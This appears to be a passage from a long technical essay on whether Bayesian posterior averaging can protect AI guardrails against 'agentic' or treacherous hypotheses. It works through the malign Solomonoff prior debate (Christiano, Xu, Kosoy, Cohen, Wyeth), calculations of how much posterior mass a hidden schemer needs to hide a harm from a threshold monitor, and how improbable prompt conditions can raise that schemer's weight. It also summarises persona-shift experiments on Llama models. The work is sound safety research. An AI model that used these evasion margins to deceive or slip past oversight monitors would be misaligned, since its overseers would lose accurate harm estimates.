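| Rule | Plan needing three wrong answers out of three | Plan needing one wrong answer out of 100 | Main weakness |
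|---|---|---|---|
| One hypothesis for the whole run | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | Once drawn, the agent controls every answer |
| A fresh draw for each question | 1 in a million | 63 in 100 | Single wrong answers are common |
| Most probable hypothesis | Never, or always if an agentic hypothesis comes first | Never, or always if an agentic hypothesis comes first | A hypothesis with little weight can come first |
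| Weighted majority vote | Never | Never | A large minority's warning counts for nothing |
| Average with a margin above e | Never | Never | A small minority's warning counts for little |

### Where averaging makes no difference

A system that answers yes or no at random, using its averaged probability of yes, is no safer than one that samples a hypothesis and answers from it. The same is true of sampled text. Lee and colleagues describe linear pooling as equivalent to a random dictatorship, in which a lottery picks one member to decide for everyone.

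Reporting the probability may not help either, if the harm is proportional to the number reported. Suppose the bridge town sends lorries over the second bridge in proportion to the reported probability that it is sound, with 100 lorries for a probability of 1. With averaging, it sends 54. With single-hypothesis sampling, it sends 90, 40 or 60, or very rarely 99 if the simulator is drawn, and the mean is again 54. If each lorry does the same amount of damage, the expected damage is the same under both methods.

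The two procedures differ when damage occurs only past a threshold. If the bridge can hold 80 lorries, sampling destroys it about one time in five and averaging never does. If it can hold only 50, averaging destroys it every time and sampling about two times in five. Averaging makes the answers less variable, which helps if the average is on the safe side of the threshold and hurts if it is not. A guardrail benefits from averaging because its developers can set the threshold with a margin.

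### The case for averaging over rival explanations

The agentic hypothesis is only one reason to average. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue for averaging mainly as a protection against overconfidence. Suppose two explanations fit the data equally well, but only one predicts that an action will do harm. They want the system to report the overall probability of harm rather than choose one explanation arbitrarily and rely on it. Ordinary training often allows such a choice, because a network that puts all its probability on one good explanation scores as well as one that spreads it over several. A Bayesian training objective rewards the network for covering all the plausible explanations.

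Bengio points out that several causal models may fit the data equally well, even with unlimited observations. For example, a town's records might show that painted bridges rust less. The paint may keep out water, or the town may paint only bridges that are already in good condition. More records of the same kind can't settle the matter, but the two explanations lead to different predictions about whether painting a rusty bridge will save it.

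Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to instructions. A safety rule may have several plausible readings, and a system that settles on one may choose one with a loophole. If the system averages over the readings instead, it can reject an action that is dangerous under only some of them.

Averaging is safer than sampling when two explanations are equally good. If one predicts certain harm and the other predicts none, the average probability of harm is 50%, and any sensible guardrail blocks the action. A system that samples one explanation lets the action through half the time. It is less clear how much of this benefit remains in real networks. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) describes it as unsettled whether approximate averaging reliably helps when new data differ from the training data, and cites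 earlier work in which a more accurate posterior did not necessarily make a network more robust.

The argument is weaker when the correct explanation has little weight. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. Averaging gives them equal votes, and this fails if the correct member is in the minority. Suppose there are 100 members and only the correct one foresees a disaster. The average is then 1%, and a guardrail with a threshold of 2% lets the action through. Averaging limits an honest warning in exactly the same way as an agent's lie, because it depends only on weight. (Bengio and colleagues' remedy is to consult the most cautious member whose theory is still plausible.)

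A true hypothesis that the system has missed has no weight, so any harm it predicts adds nothing to the average. Bengio considers this the serious kind of error, and says that including incorrect hypotheses would mostly make the system too cautious. That is right about a hypothesis that predicts a harm that would not occur. A hypothesis that wrongly rules out a harm makes an averaging system less cautious, but it only multiplies the estimated probability of harm by 1 − e, where e is the hypothesis's weight.

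Bengio and colleagues also tested averaging in a simulation. A program repeatedly chose one of ten levers that gave random rewards. Each lever's average reward depended on a hidden pattern of ten yes-or-no values, so there were 1,024 hypotheses, and each reward gave evidence about which was true. A reward above a certain limit caused an explosion and ended the episode, which otherwise lasted up to 25 turns. A guardrail removed any lever whose chance of causing an explosion, averaged over the hypotheses, exceeded a threshold. Over 10,000 episodes for each setting, no explosions occurred at low thresholds, but they were frequent at higher ones.

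None of the 1,024 hypotheses was agentic, so the experiment tests only the effect of ordinary uncertainty. Averaging also wasn't the only cause of the deaths, because at a 10% threshold the program often died even when the guardrail knew the true hypothesis. Small risks add up, and Bengio and colleagues calculate that 25 actions with a 10% risk each carry a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

To keep the total risk over 25 such actions below 2%, the guardrail would need a threshold of about 0.08% per action. At that level it would act on the lone committee member's warning, which puts the average at 1%. But an agent with 1% of the weight could also block every action by inventing a harm. If developers raised the threshold above 1% to stop the agent, the committee member's warning would no longer trigger the guardrail either.

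## How much posterior mass could agentic hypotheses hold?

Let A be an agentic hypothesis and T the true one. Bayes' rule gives their relative weights after the data come in:

posterior odds of A against T = prior odds × P(data | A) / P(data | T).

If A is d bits longer than T, a length-based prior sets the odds of A to T at 2⁻ᵈ. Only the difference in length matters, so a ten-bit gap gives the same odds whether the hypotheses are about twenty bits long or a trillion. An agent that wants influence later has a strong reason to predict well now. If A has given the data the same probability as T, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds remain at 2⁻ᵈ. More data to which both assign the same probability won't lower them.

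If A and T are the only hypotheses left, A's share of the mass is 1 / (1 + 2ᵈ).

| Length of A compared with T | A's share of the mass |
|---|---|
| 20 bits longer | 0.0001% |
| 10 bits longer | 0.1% |
| 3 bits longer | 11% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 3 bits shorter | 89% |
| 10 bits shorter | 99.9% |

In reality there are many hypotheses on each side, and their weights add up. A thousand agentic hypotheses, each ten bits longer than the true one, together hold almost as much mass as it does. From here on, d is therefore the number of bits by which the total mass of the agentic hypotheses falls short of the total mass of the honest ones.

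The agentic share climbs from 1% to 99% as d changes by only about 13 bits. Someone who thinks d is equally likely to be anywhere from −100 to +100 should therefore give a probability of only about 7% to a share between 1% and 99%, and split the rest evenly between shares below 1% and shares above 99%. A guess that agentic hypotheses hold "perhaps five per cent" is hard to justify, and the main dispute is over whether d is positive or negative.

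### The argument that hidden agents cost bits

Bengio and colleagues (2025) expect d to be well above zero. In their world model, each variable has a few direct causes. They argue that a theory with a hidden agent has to add instructions to these causal mechanisms, and that an elaborate scheme would probably need well over ten bits of instructions.

They also argue that a network approximating the posterior is always short of computing power, so making a long-term plan for a takeover would worsen its predictions elsewhere. Over a large dataset, even a tiny loss per observation would leave A with almost no posterior mass. If scheming lowered the probability that A assigns to each observation by 1%, A would lose about 14.5 bits for every thousand observations.

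This second penalty applies only if scheming takes computation away from prediction. An exact posterior has no limit on computation, and a prior based purely on length does not penalise running time. Limited computing power could even favour a schemer. Bengio and colleagues note that a system with limited resources will rely on the approximations of chemistry over the quantum equations behind them, because it cannot solve those equations for large molecules. Similarly, with the same amount of computation, a hypothesis containing a clever reasoner might predict better than an honest one that works everything out from physics.

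Bengio and colleagues (2026) also argue that, under a broad prior, most causal mechanisms lack the coordinated structure that a difficult harmful plan requires, so those that have it should occupy a small part of the space. That is plausible before any data arrive. But the data eliminate most mechanisms because they fail to predict human writing, so the posterior mass on agentic hypotheses depends on how common they are among the mechanisms that remain.

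There is also the old problem that simplicity depends on the language used to describe the hypotheses. *The Wrong Razor* (2026) shows that, for any finite set of hypotheses, every prior that gives each of them some weight is within a factor of two of a simplicity prior in some code. One way to build such a code is to give a hypothesis with prior probability p a codeword of log₂(1/p) bits, rounded up. A hypothesis with a prior of 0.3 gets two bits, which correspond to a weight of 0.25. The claim that a hidden agent adds ten bits is therefore about a particular language, and in another language the agent might add none.

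### How a simple universe could produce a schemer

Christiano's argument that d could be negative starts from the fact that the Solomonoff prior ignores running time. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, which sets out the argument, illustrates the danger with an invented programming language, python^10. Programmers have to type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks, but the language keeps Python's "exec" command, which runs quoted text as ordinary Python. The shortest way to write almost any program is therefore to call "exec" on quoted Python code. If python^10 had safety features that Python lacked, nearly all of its shortest programs would bypass them.

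Xu then asks which short program would predict what a certain person types next. The program could simulate the person's surroundings, the whole Earth, or the universe from its beginning. Simulating the universe takes vastly more computation, but the program may be shorter, because the universe probably had simpler starting conditions than the Earth. A program could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, and output whatever they choose to send.

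Xu estimates how short the description of that other universe could be, using the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Xu allows about 4 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a rule that specifies which cell to read. Xu rounds the total up to 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable.

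None of those bytes describe a scheme, because the program specifies only rules and a pattern. Life evolves, and its descendants work out that they could gain influence by predicting other universes well and then lying. Similarly, an exact description of the early Earth's physical state would not have to mention bank fraud, although bank fraud followed. Xu gives this argument in answer to the claim that malice needs extra bits. It seems right, but the program still needs bits to specify the universe.

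The inhabitants must also single out our data from everything else they might imitate. If they produce our data with probability 2⁻ⁿ, their hypothesis loses n bits of likelihood, exactly as if its description were n bits longer. If they chose their targets blindly, their hypothesis would have no advantage over the true one, because it would need as many bits to find our universe and the sensor our data come from, plus the bits that describe their own universe.

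The civilisation gains its advantage by choosing targets that matter. The true hypothesis has to specify our sensor's location among all the places data could come from, including the inside of a star. The civilisation can consider only places where somebody is about to make an important decision using a length-based prior, written in a language that happens to make the civilisation's own universe simple. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable language, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring the rest saves 20 to 30 bits for the language and about 10 for the decision. Participants in the debate call this kind of saving the "anthropic update".

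So d is the number of bits needed to specify the other universe minus the bits its inhabitants save. With Xu's figures, d is at best 128 − 40 = 88, which makes the agentic hypothesis about 3 × 10²⁶ times less probable than the non-agentic one. To make the two equally probable, the inhabitants would have to save another 88 bits by ignoring places where nobody makes decisions. For that, fewer than one in 3 × 10²⁶ of the places a program could read from would have to contain a decision-maker. This is not absurd, since the Earth alone has roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms.

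Xu also estimates that the observations revealing an important decision, and the version of the prior behind it, would contain at least a megabyte of information, which makes 128 bits negligible. But the true hypothesis explains that megabyte too, so the figure shows only how much room there is for a saving. Xu concludes that such civilisations quite likely control a non-trivial fraction of the prior for important decisions, but this depends on the actual size of the saving, which nobody has measured.

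*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes an argument by Wei Dai that removes most of the complexity penalty for describing the other universe. Suppose Adversaria, the simulators' universe, has the same laws as Predictoria, the universe they want to influence, and differs only in its starting conditions. Each simulation of Predictoria then takes about as many bits to describe as the original. If Adversaria runs a trillion of them, they outweigh the original by a trillion to one, an advantage of 40 bits. Wei Dai adds that civilisations like Adversaria's must not be much rarer than ones like Predictoria's. If only one advanced civilisation in a trillion ever ran such simulations, that rarity would cancel the 40-bit advantage.

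### What the simulators would have to do

Life appears late in a universe's history, but the simplest rules for reading data out of a universe start at the beginning. By the time anybody could control the output, it would already contain a long stretch of noise. Christiano replies, as Xu reports, that the true hypothesis has the same problem, because a camera on Earth also switches on billions of years after the start. Both hypotheses must specify a late starting time, which can take few bits even when the number is very large.

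Rival civilisations might also cancel each other out, but Xu thinks they could share the influence. If a hundred of them cared about the same decision, each could act with a probability of 1%, for a penalty of about seven bits.

Computing power is a harder problem for the argument. No program can compute the Solomonoff prior exactly, so nobody in a computable universe can use it, and no civilisation can simulate anybody who does. The inhabitants could only look for people who use a practical approximation. Such an approximation would favour fast programs, and a program that runs an entire universe until it produces a civilisation is very slow. The inhabitants would therefore have little influence over the priors that people use, even though they could influence the Solomonoff prior itself.

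If the inhabitants simulated their targets, they would also end up simulating themselves. A predictor in the simulated world would run many candidate programs, including the one for the inhabitants' own universe. The simulation would then contain a copy of the inhabitants that ran slower than they did, so it would never catch up with their next action.

Agentic hypotheses might not have to simulate everything they reason about. A job applicant can work out what an interviewer wants to hear without simulating the interviewer's brain. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* argues that a hypothesis could likewise reason in the abstract about whether aliens have built copies of the Earth, and that this reasoning could be short and fast. According to the post, the speed prior, which penalises programs for running time as well as length, therefore probably wouldn't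 solve the problem. A commenter asks how the abstract reasoner could know what the aliens want to say without simulating them. This matters because a hypothesis that can't work out what they want to say can't steer anybody in a useful direction.

Commenters on Wyeth's post debate a computable version of Solomonoff's method, limited to programs below a set length and running time. One points out that these limits usually rule out simulating our universe, which would take too much computation. The method would have to use some more efficient predictor, which isn't guaranteed to be free of goals.

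Limited computing power is a strong objection to the idea that whole universes could run inside a predictor people could build. It is a much weaker objection to a compact reasoner with goals, which is also the more worrying possibility for a neural network.

### An honest oracle that believes it is in a simulation

David Matolcsi's *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* (2024) makes a simpler argument that doesn't involve competition between short programs. In its example, humanity has a superintelligent Oracle that always predicts honestly. Aliens demand territory, and humanity asks the Oracle whether the President will approve of the outcome in ten years if humanity fights, and if it gives in. By any normal calculation humanity would win the war, so fighting looks better.

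The Oracle, however, reasons that a civilisation could simulate an oracle at a moment like this using few resources. For every real case there might be millions of simulated ones, so the Oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation. A likely purpose of such simulations is to influence real oracles. The Oracle thinks the simulators' values are probably closer to the aliens' than to humanity's, so the simulators would show it an approving President only if humanity gave in. It therefore predicts approval for giving in.

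If there were a million simulations for every real case, the agentic hypotheses would have an advantage of about 20 bits. They would then hold 99.9999% of the posterior mass, so averaging over hypotheses would provide no protection.

Matolcsi thinks humanity made two mistakes in using the Oracle. One was assuming that the Oracle and the people it advises should agree on the probabilities. A simulation designed to save compute might contain only the Oracle, so a farmer whose planet the aliens have seized has good evidence that he isn't in one. The Oracle cannot have that evidence, because it receives the farmer's protest as a line of text that a simulator could have written.

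The other mistake, which Matolcsi considers more important, is asking for a probability at all. The decision matters far more in the real world, where it settles the fate of whole planets, than in a small simulation. People should therefore weight each possibility by how much depends on the decision if that possibility is true. If the real case matters a billion times as much as one simulation, a million simulations together count for a thousandth as much as the real case.

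This seems a sensible way to make decisions, but it is hard to build into a predictor. *Some problems with making induction benign* describes hypothetical aliens who turn real planets into zoos that look just like Earth and give each zoo access to a region that the importance formula wrongly counts as valuable. Developers would have to know what matters in the universe before their system could predict anything about it. Users of a posterior average also cannot apply the weights afterwards, because they cannot tell from one number which hypotheses contributed to it.

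Matolcsi thinks this probably doesn't matter in the real world, at least in the medium term. The story is still useful because it shows how a reasoner could arrive at a large e by taking simulations seriously, without a bug or a lie anywhere in the system.

### The cost of locating the observer

Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* comes to accept part of the argument because Solomonoff induction does not assume that it runs on a computer. Its prior does not favour data from a computer over data from a dust cloud. An honest hypothesis therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a predictor on an inhabited planet. Adversaria avoids most of that extra description because it only wants to influence decision-makers. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) proves that failures of this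 general sort occur in AIXI, an idealised agent built on Solomonoff induction.

Vanessa Kosoy makes the point with a story in a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Wizards summon a godlike being into a chalk circle to save their world. Simple laws explain the world very well, but not why the being sees it from inside that circle. A simulation built around the being's point of view would explain both. Kosoy concludes that the details of the prior hardly matter, because the threat arises for any powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses refer directly to its own observations.

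Wyeth thinks the saving is limited. If Adversaria's physics is simple and fills its universe with intelligent life, the idea of "intelligence" cannot take many more bits to specify than that physics does. An honest hypothesis could use the same idea to find the predictor in Predictoria. This would stop d from falling far below zero, but even at d = −3, agentic hypotheses would hold 89% of the mass.

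Adversaria must also be simple and yet evolve intelligent life fairly early, because pointing to a very late time may take too many bits. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about universes they can never visit and have enough computing power to simulate them. The predictor in Predictoria must be able to reason about Adversaria. Wyeth compares the argument to telling someone that they were so unlikely to be a thinking being instead of a rock that a thinking creator must be responsible.

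### Does a schemer have to contain an honest hypothesis?

In the bridge town, the simulator's hypothesis was the bribery hypothesis plus ten more bits. Michael Cohen thinks treacherous hypotheses are like this in general. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 forum post about a method for imitating people safely, he argues that a treacherous hypothesis has to compute the truth and also when and how to depart from it. The part that computes the truth is itself a hypothesis, and it should be simpler than the whole.

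Christiano replies that part of a program can be longer than the whole program. A few lines of code can generate a million digits of pi, which would fill a book. A hypothesis might similarly run program X, treat its output as a program, and run that. If the honest program simulates a human being, and a human being is compressible, the simulation will be longer than the shortest program that generates it.

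Christiano anticipates a natural reply from Cohen's side, that an honest hypothesis could use the schemer's method for finding the honest program and leave out the scheming. He says the real difficulty is separating the method from the schemer. If that were always possible, developers could just use the simplest hypothesis and stop worrying.

In the Game of Life example, it is hard to see how to separate the prediction method from the scheming. The inhabitants invented the method because it would serve their goals, and nobody wrote it into the program. An honest hypothesis that borrowed the method would have to specify where in that universe to find it and how to read it without the inhabitants interfering, which might take more bits than the scheming does. Cohen's argument is strong against hypotheses in which someone has attached a schemer to a finished model of the world, but it is weak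 when the schemer built the model.

Cohen's best guess is that d is positive, while Christiano is more agnostic. If hypotheses are a trillion bits long, a hundred-bit advantage is one part in ten billion, and it would be surprising if the shortest honest and treacherous hypotheses were closer in length than that. Christiano gives significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more in favour of the treacherous hypotheses, which would leave the true hypothesis with less than 10⁻³⁰ of the posterior mass.

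Christiano adds that an advantage of 100 bits implies about 2¹⁰⁰ treacherous hypotheses at least as short as the honest one, because a program can carry useless bits. If a treacherous program is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, appending any of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible 100-bit strings to it gives a program of the same length as the honest one. The number of treacherous hypotheses doesn't affect an averaging system, because e is their total mass. It matters more for a system that consults a human whenever leading hypotheses disagree.

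### Repairing the prior

A schemer has to discover the same truth as its competitors. According to Christiano, its advantage is that it finds the truth sooner, because it replaces the developers' bad prior with a better one. This suggests improving the prior until a schemer would gain nothing by replacing it.

Kosoy proposes a prior that treats the laws of physics separately from the "bridge rules", the part of a hypothesis that connects physics to what the predictor observes. To sample a hypothesis, we first draw a program from the Solomonoff prior to serve as physics. We then draw a number n from a distribution with a very high average, and a random machine with n internal states. Finally, we pass the output of the physics through the machine, which serves as the bridge rules. These rules can be complicated without greatly lowering a hypothesis's prior probability, as long as they are easy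 to compute, so simulators no longer gain much from locating the observer with a short description.

Christiano had considered a similar idea and found a loophole. The physics could be a giant universe that runs every possible program, and the bridge rules, whose complexity is not penalized, could then select one of them. Kosoy answers that this selection would still be penalized, because a random machine with m states contains one particular machine of n states with probability about m⁻ⁿ, which is far below 2⁻ⁿ. With n = 100 and m = 1,000, that probability is 10⁻³⁰⁰, whereas the same 100 bits have a probability of about 10⁻³⁰ under an ordinary length-based prior.

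Other proposals target other savings in bits. A comment on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggests letting hypotheses refer to the predictor's own source code using few bits, so that an honest hypothesis could be specified as "find the place where this code is running". Xu discusses using very precise historical data to choose the prior's programming language at random. A civilisation would then have to simulate that history to learn whether its own universe counts as simple, and might lose the 20 or 30 bits it saved by targeting a particular language.

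Christiano finds this approach frightening because an attacker needs only one gap the developers have missed. Kosoy thinks most gaps are harmless. A bias in the prior favours simulators from universes that fit the bias, but those simulators will tend to share it and choose targets that fit it too, so they gain little against the true hypothesis. Christiano would prefer a predictor that can itself find any improvement a reasoner inside one of its hypotheses could find, but nobody in the thread claims to know how to build one.

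These repairs would probably raise d, and by a lot if Kosoy's repair works as intended. But proving that one source of advantage is gone doesn't prove that d is positive, and a difference of ten bits in either direction can decide whether agentic hypotheses hold much of the posterior mass.

### Would anyone notice a dominant agentic hypothesis?

Bengio and colleagues say that if a malicious explanation did come to dominate the posterior, people could detect it by asking the system for its explanations of the data. They also expect such an explanation to raise the system's estimates of harm.

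Detection would complement averaging if the system sampled complete hypotheses in proportion to their posterior mass and showed them to people. If agentic hypotheses held 30% of the mass (e = 0.3), twenty samples would include at least one of them 99.9% of the time. At e = 0.01, they would include one only 18% of the time, but averaging would already keep the agent from shifting a prediction by more than one percentage point.

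The Explainer, however, proposes a few relevant statements, not complete hypotheses. If it is asked why the first bridge cracked, its answer might be that the inspector took a bribe. The simulator's hypothesis gives the same explanation, so this answer would not expose that hypothesis.

Someone could instead ask directly whether a hidden operator is choosing the answers. The honest hypotheses give this a probability near zero because they contain no operator. If the operator also chooses the agentic hypothesis's answer to this question, that answer will be near zero too, so the average will be near zero whatever the value of e.

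An auditor would have a better chance of finding an agentic hypothesis by reading the hypotheses themselves instead of relying on their predictions. A theory about a bridge would look suspicious if it started with the laws of another universe, even if it never mentioned an agent. But the trained Predictor has no list of hypotheses to read, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs the network cannot express in words might never appear in its explanations.

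Nor will the estimates of harm rise if the agent chooses them, as the simulator does. More weight on an agent that puts the harm at zero makes the guardrail laxer. If the honest estimate is h and the threshold is t, the agent gets the action approved once (1 − e) × h falls below t, which happens when e is greater than 1 − t/h. For a threshold of 2%, this gives:

| Honest estimate of the harm | Mass needed to hide it | Equivalent difference in length |
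|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | 4.8% | 4.3 bits longer |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6 bits shorter |
| 20% | 90% | 3.2 bits shorter |
| 100% | 98% | 5.6 bits shorter |

Hiding a disaster that is certain to happen requires agentic hypotheses to hold nearly all of the posterior mass, but it is only about ten bits harder than hiding a borderline risk. The table also assumes that e is fixed, though it may vary with the question.

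Bengio and colleagues treat the remaining danger as a malicious process hidden in the network's weights, which would make the network depart from the posterior and so incur a penalty in training. A network that gives an agentic hypothesis the real posterior mass it holds does not depart from the posterior, so it would not incur that penalty. Bengio and colleagues also assume a neutral prior and set aside priors that somebody has engineered to steer the answers. In Christiano's argument, the prior would steer the answers even though nobody on Earth had engineered it to.

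A nearby passage in the paper suggests a stronger defence. Bengio and colleagues want the possibility of a hidden strategic actor to count towards the estimate of harm when the evidence supports it. A guardrail could follow this rule by ignoring what agentic hypotheses predict and treating each of them as a prediction of certain harm. With e at 0.7 and an honest estimate of 5%, it would then report 71.5% instead of 1.5%, and block the action. It would also block every other action, so the developers would almost certainly notice. But to apply the rule, they would need a way to recognise agentic hypotheses that doesn't depend on what those hypotheses predict.

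## Can a question raise the weight of an agentic hypothesis?

Someone in the bridge town asks whether the second bridge will stay sound if a convoy crosses it tomorrow. The honest hypotheses give that crossing a one in a thousand chance, while the simulator's hypothesis makes it certain, because the operator wants the convoy to cross and can arrange it. To answer, the system has to suppose that the convoy crosses, and this counts as evidence for the simulator's hypothesis, which made the crossing more probable.

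Before the question, the simulator's hypothesis had a weight of about 0.0006 and the honest hypotheses shared the rest. Multiplying each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave the convoy leaves 0.0006 for the simulator's hypothesis and a total of about 0.001 for the honest ones. After rescaling, the simulator's hypothesis has more than a third of the total weight, and the reported chance that the bridge stays sound rises from 0.54 to 0.71. If the question had not mentioned the convoy, the simulator could have raised that chance by less than 0.0003.

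In general, if c is the condition and w(h) is the weight of hypothesis h before the question, then

new weight of h = w(h) × P(c | h) / P(c).

Here P(c | h) is the probability h assigns to the condition, and P(c) is the posterior average of those probabilities. This is Bayes' rule with a supposition in place of data. A model's own sampled words become evidence about who is speaking in the same way. The bound on an agent's influence still holds, provided e is the agentic mass after this reweighting.

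The original e gives too little protection because a conditional answer is a fraction. The system divides the probability that the convoy crosses and the bridge stays sound by the probability that the convoy crosses. The simulator can still move each probability by at most 0.0006, but without the simulator they are only 0.00054 and 0.001, so a shift of that size changes the fraction a lot.

Now suppose the agentic hypotheses start with one millionth of the mass and are certain of the condition.

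| Probability that the honest hypotheses give the condition | Agentic mass after the question |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.0002% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% |

In the fourth row, both sides have a product of about one in a million, so they share the mass equally. An agent needs 60% of the mass to hide a 5% risk from a guardrail with a 2% threshold. This agent would reach that share with a condition to which the honest hypotheses assign a probability of about one in 1.5 million.

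An improbable condition doesn't change the weights of the hypotheses if they all give it the same probability. Twenty heads in a row have a chance of about one in a million, but supposing them leaves the weights alone unless the coin is rigged under some hypothesis. The shift in weight between two competing hypotheses depends on the ratio of the probabilities they give the condition, and a ratio of about a million cancels a prior disadvantage of 20 bits.

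The agentic hypothesis must also favour the right condition, because its probabilities for mutually exclusive conditions can sum to at most one. Suppose the convoy will cross once in the next thousand days. If the simulator's hypothesis treats every day as equally likely, it gives tomorrow a probability of one in a thousand, as the honest hypotheses do, and gains no weight relative to them.

If the conditions in questions were sampled from the system's own probabilities, a hypothesis would rarely gain much weight. By the martingale bound, a hypothesis with a weight of one in a million would have at most a two-in-a-million chance of reaching one half. But people choose their own questions, and they may ask about a condition because it is strange.

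### Text from an unusual future

The same problem arises with language models when people ask for text that would be remarkable if it existed. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a prompt as an observation from which the model infers what kind of world would contain it. Its example is an exceptionally strong game of chess, which would most likely have been played by exceptional people in 1990 but by a computer in 2022.

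Suppose someone asks a predictive model for a paper, dated a year from now, that fully solves AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Human researchers are very unlikely to solve it within a year, but a malign AI might publish a convincing fake to manipulate its readers. The request therefore makes the model give more weight to the hypothesis that a malign AI wrote the paper, and the model may then output its best guess at what such an AI would write. This can happen even if the training data contains no text by a malign AI, as long as the model gives some probability to one existing.

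Hubinger and colleagues conclude that there is a limit to how improbable a request can safely be. Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in 10,000 to a malign superintelligence already existing, and that this AI would certainly arrange for the requested text to appear. If the text would otherwise have a probability below one in 10,000, the model will return the AI's version more than half the time. If the AI would produce that text only one time in a hundred, the limit falls to one in a million.

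These are the model's probabilities, and developers may misjudge them. One suggestion in the paper is to ask about a world where a nuclear war has set back technology, so that surviving safety researchers can work for a long time without anyone building a dangerous AI. But the model may predict international politics better than its developers do, and assign such a war an extremely low probability. The request, which was meant to exclude a malign AI, would then make one more probable.

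Asking for one year of research at a time, and feeding each answer into the next question, doesn't help either. By the third round, the model's hypotheses have to account for several years of research appearing almost at once. Separate questions with ordinary conditions avoid this build-up, but if each has an independent chance p of returning a malign AI's text, the first such text should appear after about 1/p questions.

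The effect may be weaker than this suggests. As Hubinger and colleagues mention in a footnote, the model might explain a surprisingly good paper by inferring a world where alignment research is further along. Every innocent explanation adds to the probability of such a paper under the honest hypotheses, which makes a malign author a less likely explanation.

A system that reports the probabilities of facts also offers more protection against a malign agent than one that prints text. If a Scientist AI gives weight to the hypothesis that such an agent wrote a published solution, it should lower its estimate that the solution works. This helps only if the agent doesn't also choose the system's answers.

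Hubinger and colleagues treat simulators as a separate danger. For example, a lucky result from a random number generator may be more probable in a simulation whose operator finds that result convenient. Developers could reduce the risk of a malign AI author by asking only about a time before powerful AI existed, but someone could simulate that time too.

### Measuring the shift

In a small demonstration by Hubinger and colleagues, GPT-3.5 wrote a bland essay on the future of AI and credited it at the end to "an AI writer". When they asked for the author at the top of the essay instead, the model gave the name Sophia. The sentences it had already written may have shifted weight towards an AI author, but the researchers point out that its assistant training may have had the same effect, or that a credit at the end of an article may itself suggest an AI.

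Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) measured such shifts much more carefully in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They used five characters that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, rarely plays by default: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. The model read 0 to 128 yes-or-no questions about its views, each answered as the character would, and then a new question. The character would answer yes to half the questions, so a model that only learned to say yes would score no better than chance.

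The probability of answering in character followed an S-shaped curve, hardly moving at first, then rising quickly and levelling off. Bayes' rule predicts this shape. If a character starts with a weight of one in a million and each example is ten times as probable under that character as under the alternatives, its weight is about 1% after four examples, 50% after six and 99% after eight.

Bigelow and colleagues describe the curve with a formula for the log-odds of the character, meaning the logarithm of its odds against all the alternatives:

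log-odds after N examples = b + γ × N^(1−α).

The constant b reflects the character's starting weight, γ the strength of the evidence, and α how quickly each further example adds less evidence. If α were zero, every example would count equally, as in the calculation above. If α were 0.5, doubling the evidence would take four times as many examples.

Adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity also pushed it towards or away from each character. This moved the whole curve sideways, as if it had changed the character's starting weight. The formula, fitted at some strengths of this push and tested at others, predicted the model's probabilities with a correlation of 0.98. It also predicted how many examples the character needed to overtake the alternatives, with a correlation of 0.97. Two other small models gave similar results, but the larger Llama-3.1-70B began to match the characters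 after only a few examples.

The fit is impressive, but the formula has several adjustable constants and describes averages over many contexts better than single runs. The fit shows that the model's answers shift roughly as they would if the model were reweighting hypotheses.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for the same shift inside the network. They recorded the internal activity typical of three characters in Llama-3.1-8B, then gave the model up to 128 statements by one of them. For each number of statements, they calculated the mixture of the three patterns that best matched the model's activity. The speaker's share rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 with 128, and the other two fell to nearly zero. A second model behaved similarly. Nobody knows the correct posterior for these statements, so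 Yan and colleagues call the result qualitative. The method also forces the three characters' shares to add up to 1, so it could not detect a fourth character.

Models also seem to infer authorship from style. The 2026 study *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* had Llama-3.1-70B summarise 30 news articles as each of 22 characters, then asked the model, in character or as its usual Assistant, whether it had written each summary. The Assistant claimed a text less often when its own word predictions were more uncertain than those of the character who wrote it (correlation −0.88 across ten characters). This would make sense if the model were comparing how well each possible author explains the text, but the study did not identify a mechanism inside the network.

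A model's beliefs may not always move steadily in one direction. *Stories in Space* (2026) questioned a model after every sentence of a story and extended the Bayesian account to cover shifts that are less regular than those produced by a list of similar examples.

In the experiments with characters, evidence built up over many mild statements, whereas Hubinger and colleagues worry about a single extreme condition favouring a hypothesis that otherwise has very little weight. The S-shaped curves make their argument more plausible, but a network may handle one extreme condition quite differently from a hundred mild ones.

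### Refusing improbable conditions

Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose that a guardrail should reject any question whose condition is impossible. If the condition has probability zero, the answer is calculated as zero divided by zero, so training cannot favour one answer over another. A hidden agent could then choose any answer without making a detectable error.

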